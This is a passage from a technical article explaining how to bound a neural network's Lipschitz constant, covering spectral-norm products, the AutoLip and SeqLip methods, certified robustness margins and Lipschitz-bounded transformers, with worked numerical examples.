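# AutoLip and SeqLip: estimating a neural network's Lipschitz constant from layer norms and singular vectors

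## What the Lipschitz constant of a network is and why upper bounds on it matter

A neural network's Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. It is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Scaman and Virmaux introduced two methods for bounding it, AutoLip and SeqLip, in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who first wrote down a condition of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras et al., *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

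Interest in the constant grew with the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ imperceptibly from ordinary ones but that an image classifier labels differently. A small Lipschitz constant limits how much such a perturbation can change the network's output. The constant also appears in theoretical bounds on how well a network generalises to new data, and in the training of some image generators.

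### Networks and their constants

A feed-forward network alternates two kinds of step. An affine map multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. An activation function then acts on each coordinate separately. With K affine maps the network is

f(x) = T_K(ρ_{K−1}( … ρ_1(T_1(x)) … )), where T_k(x) = M_k x + b_k

and each ρ_k is an activation. The commonest activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme, since a convolution is multiplication by a large and very repetitive matrix.

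The Lipschitz constant L of f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

with ‖·‖ the Euclidean length of a vector. The words "for all inputs" make this the global constant. A local constant restricts x and y to some neighbourhood and can be a good deal smaller.

Some architectures have no finite global Lipschitz constant. The standard attention layer of a transformer, for example, becomes more sensitive as its input grows, so no single L holds for every input. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes this result. SeqLip applies to plain chains of layers, which always have a finite constant if their activations have bounded slopes.

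### How far a matrix stretches a vector

The matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the unit circle to an ellipse. The ellipse's long half-axis has length √45 ≈ 6.71 and its short half-axis has length √5 ≈ 2.24. These two lengths are the singular values of M.

Each singular value has an input direction, called its right singular vector, and an output direction, called its left singular vector. M sends the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to 6.71 times the unit vector (1, 3)/√10, which is the tip of the long axis, so these two unit vectors are the leading right and left singular vectors of M. For the short axis, M sends (1, −1)/√2 to 2.24 times (3, −1)/√10. The two right singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, and so are the two left ones. Every matrix, of whatever shape, has a decomposition of this kind, written M = U Σ Vᵀ, where U contains the left singular vectors, the diagonal matrix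 Σ contains the singular values, and V contains the right singular vectors.

The spectral norm ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of M, here 6.71. It is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, so it is also the Lipschitz constant of x ↦ Mx + b, since the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

Now let a second matrix act after the first. The first stretches x by at most ‖M_1‖ and the second stretches the result by at most ‖M_2‖, so

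‖M_2 M_1 x‖ ≤ ‖M_2‖ ‖M_1 x‖ ≤ ‖M_2‖ ‖M_1‖ ‖x‖.

The norm of a product is thus at most the product of the norms. The two are equal only when M_1 maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that M_2 stretches most, which usually doesn't happen. For example, let M_1 be the matrix M above and let M_2 be the row (1, −1), whose norm is √2 and whose leading input direction is (1, −1)/√2. The leading output direction of M_1 makes an angle of about 63 degrees with that line. The product of the norms is √2 × 6.71 ≈ 9.49, while M_2 M_1 is the row (−1, −5), whose norm is √26 ≈ 5.10.

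The same argument works for any functions with Lipschitz constants, linear or not, and AutoLip builds on it.

### The Jacobian and its activation masks

The Jacobian J(x) of a network is the matrix of its partial derivatives at x. It describes, to first order, what the network does to a small change in x. A theorem that goes back to Hans Rademacher guarantees that a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian at almost every point, and the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over those points:

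L = sup over x of ‖J(x)‖.

For a smooth function, the equality L = sup ‖J‖ follows from two bounds. Along the straight line from x to y, the output changes by at most sup ‖J‖ per unit of distance, so L cannot exceed the supremum. At any point x, a tiny step along the leading right singular vector of J(x) changes the output by almost exactly ‖J(x)‖ times the length of the step, so L cannot be smaller than the supremum either.

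For a feed-forward network the chain rule gives the Jacobian in closed form:

J(x) = M_K D_{K−1} M_{K−1} … M_2 D_1 M_1.

Each D_k is an activation mask, a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation functions at the values x produces in layer k. ReLU has slope 1 on positive numbers and 0 on negative ones, so its mask keeps some coordinates and sets the others to zero. Softplus, tanh and the sigmoid have slopes between 0 and 1. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid a constant of 1, which a survey by Luo and colleagues corrects to 1/4, though the larger value still gives a valid upper bound. Two newer activations, GELU and Swish, reach slopes of about 1.13 and 1.1 according to the same survey, so a mask with entries between 0 and 1 does not describe them.

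Putting a ReLU between the two matrices of the earlier example gives the network g(x) = ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂), which has two hidden units and four possible masks.

| Units switched on | Jacobian | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| both | (−1, −5) | 5.10 |
| first only | (3, 0) | 3.00 |
| second only | (−4, −5) | 6.40 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant of g is √41 ≈ 6.40. This is well below the upper bound of 9.49 given by the product of norms, but above 5.10, the value for the network with both units on. The first unit partly cancels the second, so the output is more sensitive when the first unit is off.

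All four masks in the table are reachable, meaning that some input produces each of them, but some networks have masks that no input produces. The one-variable network 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0 for x below 0, slope 2 between 0 and 1, and slope −1 above 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. A mask that blocked the first unit and passed the second would give a slope of −3, but it is unreachable because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. Maximising the absolute slope over all masks therefore gives 3, which is too high. Including unreachable masks can never give a value that is too low, because extra masks cannot lower a maximum.

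The extra masks do no harm in the special case of ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, no biases and every output weight equal to 1, which *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) treats. For these networks, L is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the hidden units' weight vectors. ReLU(a·x) is the larger of 0 and a·x, so f(x) is the maximum of z·x over all the subset sums z. The rate of change of f is therefore at most the length of the longest z. Since f(0) = 0, a unit step from the origin in the direction of that z changes f by at least this length, so the bound is attained. If the two-unit example had a plus sign instead of the minus sign, its subset sums would be (0, 0), (3, 0), (4, 5) and (7, 5), and its Lipschitz constant would be √74 ≈ 8.60.

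### Upper bounds, lower bounds and other estimates

Two hidden units allow four masks, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. For three layers, even approximating L within any fixed factor is NP-hard, as Das, Froese and colleagues note in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026). In practice people use estimates of L instead, and it matters a great deal whether an estimate is above or below L.

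An upper bound is a number that is at least L, such as the product of the layers' spectral norms. A lower bound is a number that is at most L, and is easy to compute. Dividing the change in output by the change in input for any pair of inputs gives one, as does the norm of the Jacobian at a single point. Scaman and Virmaux obtain lower bounds by taking the largest Jacobian norm over a dataset, over a grid of inputs, or along a simulated annealing run (a random search that explores less as it goes on). A fine grid gives a bound close to L when the input has up to about five dimensions, but is impractical for images. Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't help with ReLU networks, because their Jacobian is constant on each linear piece and the gradient of its norm is therefore zero there.

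The gradient that software computes at a single point can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, which makes it invalid as a lower bound. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has slope 1 everywhere. The software library PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0, twice the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that the chain rule fails in this way only for a set of ReLU networks of measure zero.

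Some estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. CLEVER, a method from 2018, samples gradient norms around an input, fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest of them and uses the end-point of that distribution as its estimate. The result may be above or below the true local constant, and Luo and colleagues state that it yields no formal certificate. A search that tries to maximise over masks and may stop early has a similar defect, which will matter for SeqLip. In the one-variable example above, where L is 2, such a search could end at 3, 2 or 1, and the user could not tell from the output whether the result was too high, exact or too low.

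Numerical error can also make a bound invalid even when its formula is correct. Power iteration, the usual way to compute the largest singular value of a big matrix, approaches that value from below, so a product of norms computed with it can be slightly too small. A certified bound is a number proved to be at least L after accounting for such errors.

### What a margin guarantees

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Suppose that at some input x the winning score exceeds a rival's by a margin m, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. A perturbation δ changes that difference by at most L‖δ‖, so what remains of the margin is at least m − L‖δ‖. This is positive whenever

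‖δ‖ < m/L,

and within that distance the rival cannot overtake the winner. With more than two classes one repeats the calculation for every rival and keeps the smallest radius. Often only a constant L_F for the whole vector of scores is available. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, then use the radius m/(√2 L_F), where the √2 is the length of the vector (1, −1) that subtracts one score from another. Either way the guarantee concerns stability only. As Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong at x has a certificate for staying wrong nearby.

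If we use an upper bound in place of L in this calculation, the radius shrinks but the statement remains true. An estimate that is 20 percent too small would give a radius of m/(0.8L) = 1.25 m/L, which is 25 percent larger than the argument supports.

The two-unit network shows how the decision can change within that extra quarter of the radius. Let the first class have the score 7 + ReLU(3x₁) and the second the score ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂). The difference of the scores is the earlier g plus 7, so its constant is still 6.40. At the input (−1, 2) the scores are 7 and 6, so the margin is 1 and the true radius is 1/6.40 ≈ 0.156. Sampling gradients only at inputs where both units are on would give a constant of 5.10, which is 20 percent too low, and a radius of 0.196. But a step of length 0.16 from (−1, 2) in the direction (4, 5) raises the second score to 7.02 and flips the decision. The product of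 norms, 9.49, gives a radius of 0.105, which is correct but a third smaller than necessary.

Even a better argument could not establish the larger radius if L is all we know about the network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the margin guarantee is tight, meaning that some function with the same constant and margin reaches a tie at exactly the guaranteed distance.

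A loose upper bound on L is safe but certifies very little. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose a layer-by-layer upper bound was on a convolutional network trained without regularisation. The bound was 39.9 times the largest gradient norm they could find. Replacing that global maximum with the largest gradient norm found near each data point would have enlarged the certified radius by a further factor of only 1.13, and the smallest perturbation found by an attack was 1.82 times larger again. The largest gradient norm found is a lower bound on L, so 39.9 may overstate how loose the upper bound was. Even so, most of the gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation found seems to have come from the bound on L.

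## From the product of layer norms to AutoLip, 2013 to 2018

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' spectral norms. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues derived it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that named adversarial examples. Scaman and Virmaux knew of no earlier upper bound. AutoLip extends the product bound from chains of layers to programs with branches.

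### The product of spectral norms

ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so a layer that computes ReLU(Mx + b) has a constant of at most ‖M‖. Composing layers multiplies these bounds, so a network with K layers has

L ≤ ‖M_K‖ ‖M_{K−1}‖ … ‖M_1‖.

Szegedy and colleagues computed these norms for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They used the Fourier transform for the convolutions. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency of an image separately, so the transform splits the convolution's full matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest norm among the small matrices is the norm of the full matrix. The eight norms ranged from 2.75 for the first convolution to 11 for the fifth, and their product is about 7.9 × 10⁵.

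Even this number depends on Szegedy and colleagues' assumption that max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch of an image, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. That is correct if the patches don't overlap, but AlexNet's do. A pixel that is the largest in four overlapping patches appears four times in the output, so changing it by 1 changes the output by a vector of length 2.

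Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) fixed the bounds instead. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training tends to become unstable when nothing limits the discriminator's slope, so Miyato and colleagues divide each of its weight matrices by an estimate of that matrix's spectral norm. Every layer then has norm 1, so the product of the norms is also 1.

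For convolutions, Miyato and colleagues took a shortcut that breaks this guarantee. They flattened the kernel, the small array of weights that slides over the image, into a matrix with one row per output channel, and divided the weights by the norm of that matrix. A kernel with one input channel, one output channel and nine entries of 1/3 has a flattened norm of 1, but it triples every pixel of a constant image, except near the edges. A 3 × 3 kernel with flattened norm 1 can have a true norm of up to 3, so ten such layers could have a Lipschitz constant of up to 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000. Miyato and colleagues note that the two norms differ by a fixed factor. This difference would matter for a robustness certificate, though it hardly matters for stabilising training.

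### Bounding a whole computation graph

Many networks have branches that split and rejoin, and the product formula does not cover them. Scaman and Virmaux start from the way software differentiates a function, which is to break it into simple operations. Write

θ_0 = x, θ_k = g_k(θ_0, …, θ_{k−1}) for k = 1, …, K, and θ_K = f(x).

Each θ_k is a node of the computation graph, and each g_k is an operation such as a sum, a sine or a matrix multiplication. The chain rule gives the Jacobian of every node in terms of the Jacobians of earlier ones:

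Dθ_k = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} (∂_i g_k) Dθ_i,

where ∂_i g_k is the partial derivative of g_k with respect to node i. AutoLip replaces every matrix in this formula by a bound on its norm:

L_0 = 1, L_k = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} max_z ‖∂_i g_k(z)‖ · L_i.

The maximum runs over the values z that the nodes may take. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so by induction L_k is at least ‖Dθ_k‖ at every input. The last value, L_K, is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f, and one forward pass through the graph computes it. The printed algorithm starts the sum at i = 1, which must be a misprint because that would leave out the input node and make every L_k zero.

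AutoLip fixes nodes that don't depend on x at their actual values before it maximizes the norm of the derivative. For example, f(x) = Wx can be represented with W as its own node, so that the final operation multiplies two nodes. The derivative of that operation with respect to x is the value of the W node. If that value could be any matrix, the maximum would be infinite. Because AutoLip fixes W, it returns ‖W‖, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

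Scaman and Virmaux illustrate the recursion with the function

f(x) = ln(1 + e^{x/2}) + |x/2 − ω sin x|,

where ω is a positive constant.

| Node | Operation | Bound L_k |
|---|---|---|
| θ_0 | x | 1 |
| θ_1 | θ_0/2 | 1/2 |
| θ_2 | ω | 0 |
| θ_3 | sin θ_0 | 1 |
| θ_4 | θ_1 − θ_2 θ_3 | 1/2 + ω |
| θ_5 | \|θ_4\| | 1/2 + ω |
| θ_6 | ln(1 + e^{θ_1}) | 1/2 |
| θ_7 | θ_5 + θ_6 | 1 + ω |

The result, 1 + ω, is exact. For large positive x, the logarithm has slope close to 1/2, and the expression inside the absolute value is positive with slope 1/2 − ω cos x. At odd multiples of π, cos x = −1, so the total slope at these points approaches 1 + ω as x grows. The terms approach their steepest slopes together and with the same sign, so adding their bounds gives the exact constant.

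For a feed-forward network the recursion reduces to the product of spectral norms. To prove this, let the affine maps be the odd nodes and the activations the even ones:

θ_{2k−1} = M_k θ_{2k−2} + b_k and θ_{2k} = ρ_k(θ_{2k−1}).

Apart from constants, each node depends only on the one before it, so each sum has a single term. The derivative of the affine node is M_k for every input, so L_{2k−1} = ‖M_k‖ L_{2k−2}. The derivative of the activation node is its activation mask, whose norm is its largest entry in absolute value. For ReLU the maximum is 1, so L_{2k} = L_{2k−1}. With L_0 = 1, the recursion gives ‖M_K‖ … ‖M_1‖ at the last affine map. Using the sigmoid's true maximum slope of 1/4 makes the result smaller than this product by a factor of 4 for every sigmoid layer.

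### The norm of a convolution by automatic differentiation

Running the recursion on an image classifier requires the spectral norms of its convolutions. A convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel that maps 64 channels to 64 channels has only 36,864 weights, but on 32 × 32 images the matrix that represents it is 65,536 × 65,536, with about 4.3 billion entries.

For a matrix M, power iteration (also called the power method) starts from a random vector v, replaces v by MᵀMv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by the square of that vector's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate, and ‖Mv‖ approaches ‖M‖.

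Scaman and Virmaux obtain MᵀMv without ever forming M. For an affine map f(x) = Mx + b, define

g(v) = ½ ‖f(v) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(v) = ½ ‖Mv‖², and its gradient is MᵀMv. A library such as PyTorch computes this gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the layer. The layer's own code handles strides and padding at the image's edges, so the user needs no formula for them.

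The method converges quickly on the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose norm is √45 ≈ 6.7082. Starting from v = (1, 0), ‖Mv‖ is 5 at first, 6.6717 after one round and 6.7078 after two. Each round shrinks the unwanted component ninefold relative to the leading one, because the squared singular values are 45 and 5. The method needs many more rounds when the two largest singular values are close together. Repeating the procedure yields further singular values and their vectors, which SeqLip also needs.

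### Lost cancellation and lost alignment

AutoLip doesn't account for cancellation between branches. Suppose a program copies x into two nodes and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but AutoLip adds the two branches' bounds and returns 1 + 1 = 2. If the program computed x − x as a single operation, the partial derivative would be 0 and AutoLip would return the correct constant. The bound therefore depends on how the program computes the function, as well as on the function itself.

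AutoLip multiplies the layer norms and does not account for misalignment between the singular vectors of successive layers, so it can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. For the two-unit network g(x) = ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂), it gives 9.49, while the true constant is 6.40.

Treating each hidden unit as a separate node can sometimes trade one kind of loss for the other. For g, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 6.40, for a total of 9.40, slightly better than 9.49. But splitting a layer into units can also give a much worse bound. The sum of ReLU(x_i) over a hundred coordinates has Lipschitz constant 10. The layer-by-layer product is also 10, since the first matrix is the identity and the second is a row of a hundred ones. The unit-by-unit sum is 100, because it does not account for the hundred gradients being perpendicular.

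AutoLip also discards the sign of the activation slopes. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers functions such as σ(3x) − σ(2x), where the activation σ has slopes between 0 and 1. The function's slope is 3s − 2t for some s and t in that range, so it can't exceed 3 in absolute value. AutoLip gives 3 + 2 = 5, the bound needed if σ could also have slope −1.

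### When AutoLip returns infinity

Scaman and Virmaux describe AutoLip as an algorithm for any automatically differentiable function, but they assume that one can compute and efficiently maximise the partial derivatives of every operation. AutoLip returns a finite number only if those maxima are finite.

Multiplying two nodes that both depend on x can violate this condition, because the derivative of θ_1 θ_2 with respect to θ_1 is θ_2, which may be unbounded. If it is, AutoLip returns an infinite bound. This is correct for x · x, since x² gets steeper without limit, but wrong for x · h(x) with h(x) = 1/(1 + x²), whose true constant is 1. The derivative of that product with respect to the h node is x, and AutoLip can't take into account that h is tiny wherever x is large.

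If the factors in a product have bounded ranges, one can supply those ranges to the algorithm. In sin x · cos x, both factors lie between −1 and 1, which gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2, while the true constant is 1. But the formal definition in the 2018 paper restricts only the constant nodes, so read literally, it would give infinity here too. A conference reviewer objected that Scaman and Virmaux had tested AutoLip only on sequential networks despite its claimed generality. The published experiments still use only sequential networks, where this problem with products doesn't arise.

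For each token, an attention layer in a transformer computes a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of two quantities that both come from the input. AutoLip returns infinity for such a layer, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the layer's Lipschitz constant is in fact infinite. In the proof, one token is zero, and the layer's sensitivity to that token grows with the variance of the others.

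For example, let the tokens x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 0, t and −t, and let the layer's output at the first position be the average of the tokens with weights proportional to e^{x₁x_j}. At x₁ = 0 the three weights are equal. Raising x₁ slightly above 0 shifts weight from −t to t, and the output changes at a rate of 2t²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

### Layer-wise bounds on transformers

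A finite bound for standard attention requires limiting the size of the input, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) states that all existing upper bounds do this. To limit the input, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) caps the size of the input embeddings. It also caps the norms of all other weight matrices after each training step, removes layer normalisation, and scales the attention scores down more strongly than usual.

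Their calculation follows AutoLip's rules, with ranges supplied for the products. A first pass through the network bounds the size of the activations at each layer, which makes the derivatives inside attention finite. A second pass adds and multiplies Lipschitz constants. Each block computes (1 − α)x + α · block(x) for a small α, so a bound L before the block becomes (1 − α)L + αL · L_block after it.

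Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly.

| Model | Upper bound | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Matrix norms capped at 8 (best of three variants) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Matrix norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unmodified baseline | infinite | 39.4% |

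The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ needed four times as much training data as the baseline to match its accuracy. Newhouse (2025) reports different bounds in *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, a thesis from two months earlier: 10²⁷⁴ at the baseline's accuracy, and 600 instead of 10 at 21 percent accuracy.

These bounds measure a change in the input by its root-mean-square size at the most affected token, so they aren't directly comparable with Euclidean ones. But a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate in any norm, because with a margin of 10 it guarantees stability only for perturbations smaller than about 10⁻²⁶³.

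It's hard to tell how much of this is looseness. Newhouse and colleagues report that the largest activation in the model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, against 148,480 in the baseline, and conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. This evidence is indirect, because the size of an activation doesn't measure its sensitivity to the input.

The printed formula for the fully connected blocks also seems to contain a mistake. Newhouse and colleagues divide the GELU activation by its maximum slope, 1.1289, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1, and then divide the block's bound by 1.1289 again. This makes the bound too small by that factor for each such block. The difference is irrelevant for a bound of 10²⁶⁴, but anyone using a bound of 10 as a guarantee would need to recompute it first.

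Controlling the weights reduces accuracy much less on small fully connected networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers, each with about 45 percent accuracy. The product bound was 7,618.8 for the network trained ordinarily and 15.2 for the one trained with capped norms. The capped network also lost accuracy more slowly under adversarial attack.

### Training a network for a small product

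Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is useful if training keeps it small. They cite earlier measurements in which the bound was too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰, and they attribute such gaps to features of the network that training can change.

Dead units can make the product of layer norms much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then y is never negative, so z is always 0, but the product of the norms is a million. The product also ignores biases, which determine whether units reach their steepest slopes at the same input or at different ones. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with one hidden layer of d units where the product grows in proportion to d, while the true constant can be anything from 0 to a similar size depending only on the biases.

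The scale of the weights can also make the product loose. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged, but doing this to the first unit of the two-unit network raises the product from 9.49 to about 640. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 1.58 and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor instead lowers the product to 8.60.

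No rescaling of this network can bring the product of norms below 8.60. Changing the minus sign between the two units to a plus leaves the product unchanged, and the new network has a true constant of √74 ≈ 8.60. A bound closer to the original network's constant of 6.40 must use the fact that ReLU's slopes are never negative.

Kuang and colleagues measured the effect of rescaling on a three-layer ReLU network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. A search for the best rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, lowered it to 17.88 but took nearly five minutes. Rescaling achieved a little over half of that reduction.

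Their training method adds a multiple of the product bound to the loss and adjusts the multiplier until the bound meets a chosen target. This can work because many weight settings of a large network compute nearly the same function, and the penalty steers training towards those with a small product. They also replace ReLU with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. This pair moves around a circle at a constant rate as the input changes, so no unit is ever dead, and the weights can replace the biases.

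They compared this method on MNIST with four architectures that guarantee a Lipschitz bound by construction, at ten targets between 10 and 100. It reached the lowest training loss at the seven largest targets, but one of the existing architectures did better at the three smallest. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 percent for every method at every target, so the lower training loss made little practical difference on this task.

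The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. With the constant limited to 1 in a norm that each network learned, the method's reconstruction error on the training images was 12 to 24 percent below that of principal component analysis, the best affine method. ReLU networks trained with the same penalty did no better than principal component analysis at any size, so the gain depended on the new activation. Only the rescaling part of this approach applies to a ReLU network already trained without the penalty.

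## SeqLip: masks between the singular factors of consecutive layers

SeqLip removes some of AutoLip's overestimate when the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers don't line up. It applies only to feed-forward networks, whose Jacobian J(x) is a chain of weight matrices M_k with an activation mask D_k between each consecutive pair. AutoLip bounds each matrix separately, while Scaman and Virmaux bound each mask together with the matrices on either side of it, so their bound depends on how well the singular vectors of those matrices align. They first let the masks vary freely, then split each inner weight matrix between the two masks beside it.

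### Letting the masks vary freely

The masks in J(x) depend on the input x, and the mask of one layer depends on what the earlier layers did. Scaman and Virmaux drop this dependence. Every activation slope lies between 0 and 1, so they replace the masks that inputs produce by all masks with entries in that range. The result is the formal constant:

max over all σ_k ∈ [0,1]^{n_k} of ‖M_K diag(σ_{K−1}) M_{K−1} … diag(σ_1) M_1‖.

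Here n_k is the number of units in hidden layer k, and σ_k is a list of n_k slopes. The name comes from *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022), which points out that most work on global Lipschitz constants studies this quantity and not L itself. For example, *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) uses the same relaxation but writes the norm as a polynomial in the slopes.

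One can prove without derivatives that the formal constant is at least L. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) describes an activation by the slopes of its chords, the straight lines that join two points on its graph. Every chord of ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. For instance, ReLU rises from 0 to 3 between inputs −1 and 3, so that chord has slope 3/4.

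Now send two inputs x and y through the network. At each unit, the activation multiplies the difference between the two incoming values by a chord slope, and the biases cancel. Therefore

f(x) − f(y) = M_K C_{K−1} M_{K−1} … C_1 M_1 (x − y),

where each C_k is a diagonal matrix of chord slopes. This equation is exact. The matrix product in it is one of the candidates in the maximum above, so the output changes by at most the formal constant times ‖x − y‖.

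The two-unit network g(x) = ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂) provides a check. Its hidden units receive 3 and 4 at (1, 0), and −3 and −4 at (−1, 0), so both chord slopes are 1/2. M_1 maps the input difference (2, 0) to (6, 8). Halving both entries and subtracting the second from the first gives 3 − 4 = −1, which is the change in g from (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, proved the inequality for a wider class of activations, with a suitable range of slopes for each. The slopes run from −1 to 1 for the absolute value, and from about −0.09 to 1 for Swish multiplied by 10/11. The paper also shows that the formal constant is at least ‖M_K … M_1‖, the norm of the network with every unit switched on. The two are equal if all the weights are non-negative, because then no two paths through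 the network can cancel and switching a unit off cannot increase the norm.

### Cutting the chain at the singular values

The formal constant is still hard to compute, because all the masks appear in a single maximisation. Scaman and Virmaux separate them with the singular value decomposition M_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ. To make Σ_k square, keep only as many singular vectors as the smaller dimension of M_k. For three weight matrices the masked product is then

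U_3 Σ_3 V_3ᵀ D_2 U_2 Σ_2 V_2ᵀ D_1 U_1 Σ_1 V_1ᵀ.

U_3 at the left end and V_1ᵀ at the right end don't affect the norm, because the columns of U_3 and V_1 are perpendicular unit vectors. That leaves Σ_2 in the middle. Its square root Σ_2^{1/2} is the diagonal matrix of the square roots of the singular values, and one copy goes to each side:

(Σ_3 V_3ᵀ D_2 U_2 Σ_2^{1/2}) (Σ_2^{1/2} V_2ᵀ D_1 U_1 Σ_1).

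Each bracket now contains a single mask. The norm of the product is at most the product of the two norms, and one can maximise each norm over its own mask without regard to the other. The same cut works in every inner layer of a deeper network, and the result is

exact SeqLip = ∏_{k=1}^{K−1} max over σ_k ∈ [0,1]^{n_k} of ‖Σ̃_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ diag(σ_k) U_k Σ̃_k‖,

where Σ̃_k is Σ_k for the first and last layers and Σ_k^{1/2} for the layers between them.

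The printed formula has σ_{k+1} inside the norm, although its maximum runs over σ_k. This must be a misprint, because the mask between M_k and M_{k+1} has one entry for each unit of layer k. The vector σ_{k+1} has n_{k+1} slopes, so it fits there only if the two layers are equally wide. The line above the formula has the same error. It starts with a mask called σ_K, but a network with K weight matrices has only K − 1 masks.

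The matrix V_{k+1}ᵀ diag(σ_k) U_k in the middle of each factor is a table of masked inner products. Its top left entry is

⟨σ_k · v, u⟩ = σ_{k,1} v_1 u_1 + σ_{k,2} v_2 u_2 + …,

where u is the leading left singular vector of M_k, v is the leading right singular vector of M_{k+1}, and the dot means multiplication entry by entry. With every slope equal to 1 this is the cosine of the angle between u and v. A mask can make it larger by removing terms of the wrong sign. The other entries do the same for the remaining pairs of singular vectors, and the singular values on either side weight each pair by how much it matters. Luo and colleagues present SeqLip only through a simpler formula that uses the leading vectors and the singular-value ratios. Scaman and Virmaux derived that formula as an upper bound on SeqLip, so it can be looser than SeqLip itself.

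Giving each side the square root is a choice. Any two powers of Σ_k that multiply to Σ_k would also give an upper bound, and the best choice depends on the network. Take

M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ, M_2 = the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1/4, M_3 = (1, 1),

with no biases. This network computes 1.25 · ReLU(x), so L = 1.25. With square roots, each bracket has a maximum of √(1 + 1/4), and their product is exactly 1.25. If all of Σ_2 went into the bracket with M_1, the bound would be about 1.46. AutoLip gives 2. But if M_3 is (1, 0) instead, then L = 1, and the square roots give 1.12, while putting all of Σ_2 into the bracket with M_1 gives 1.03.

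### Three inequalities between L and AutoLip

Exact SeqLip is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and is never worse than AutoLip:

L ≤ formal constant ≤ exact SeqLip ≤ AutoLip.

The chord argument proves the left inequality. The middle one follows from considering the masks that attain the formal constant. The norm of their masked product is at most the product of its brackets' norms, and each bracket's norm is at most that bracket's maximum.

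The inequality on the right holds because V_{k+1}ᵀ, diag(σ_k) and U_k all have norm at most 1. The k-th factor is therefore at most ‖Σ̃_{k+1}‖ ‖Σ̃_k‖. The norms of the first and last weight matrices appear once in the product of these bounds. Every inner layer appears in two neighbouring factors and contributes √‖M_k‖ to each, which makes ‖M_k‖ altogether. For three layers the product is

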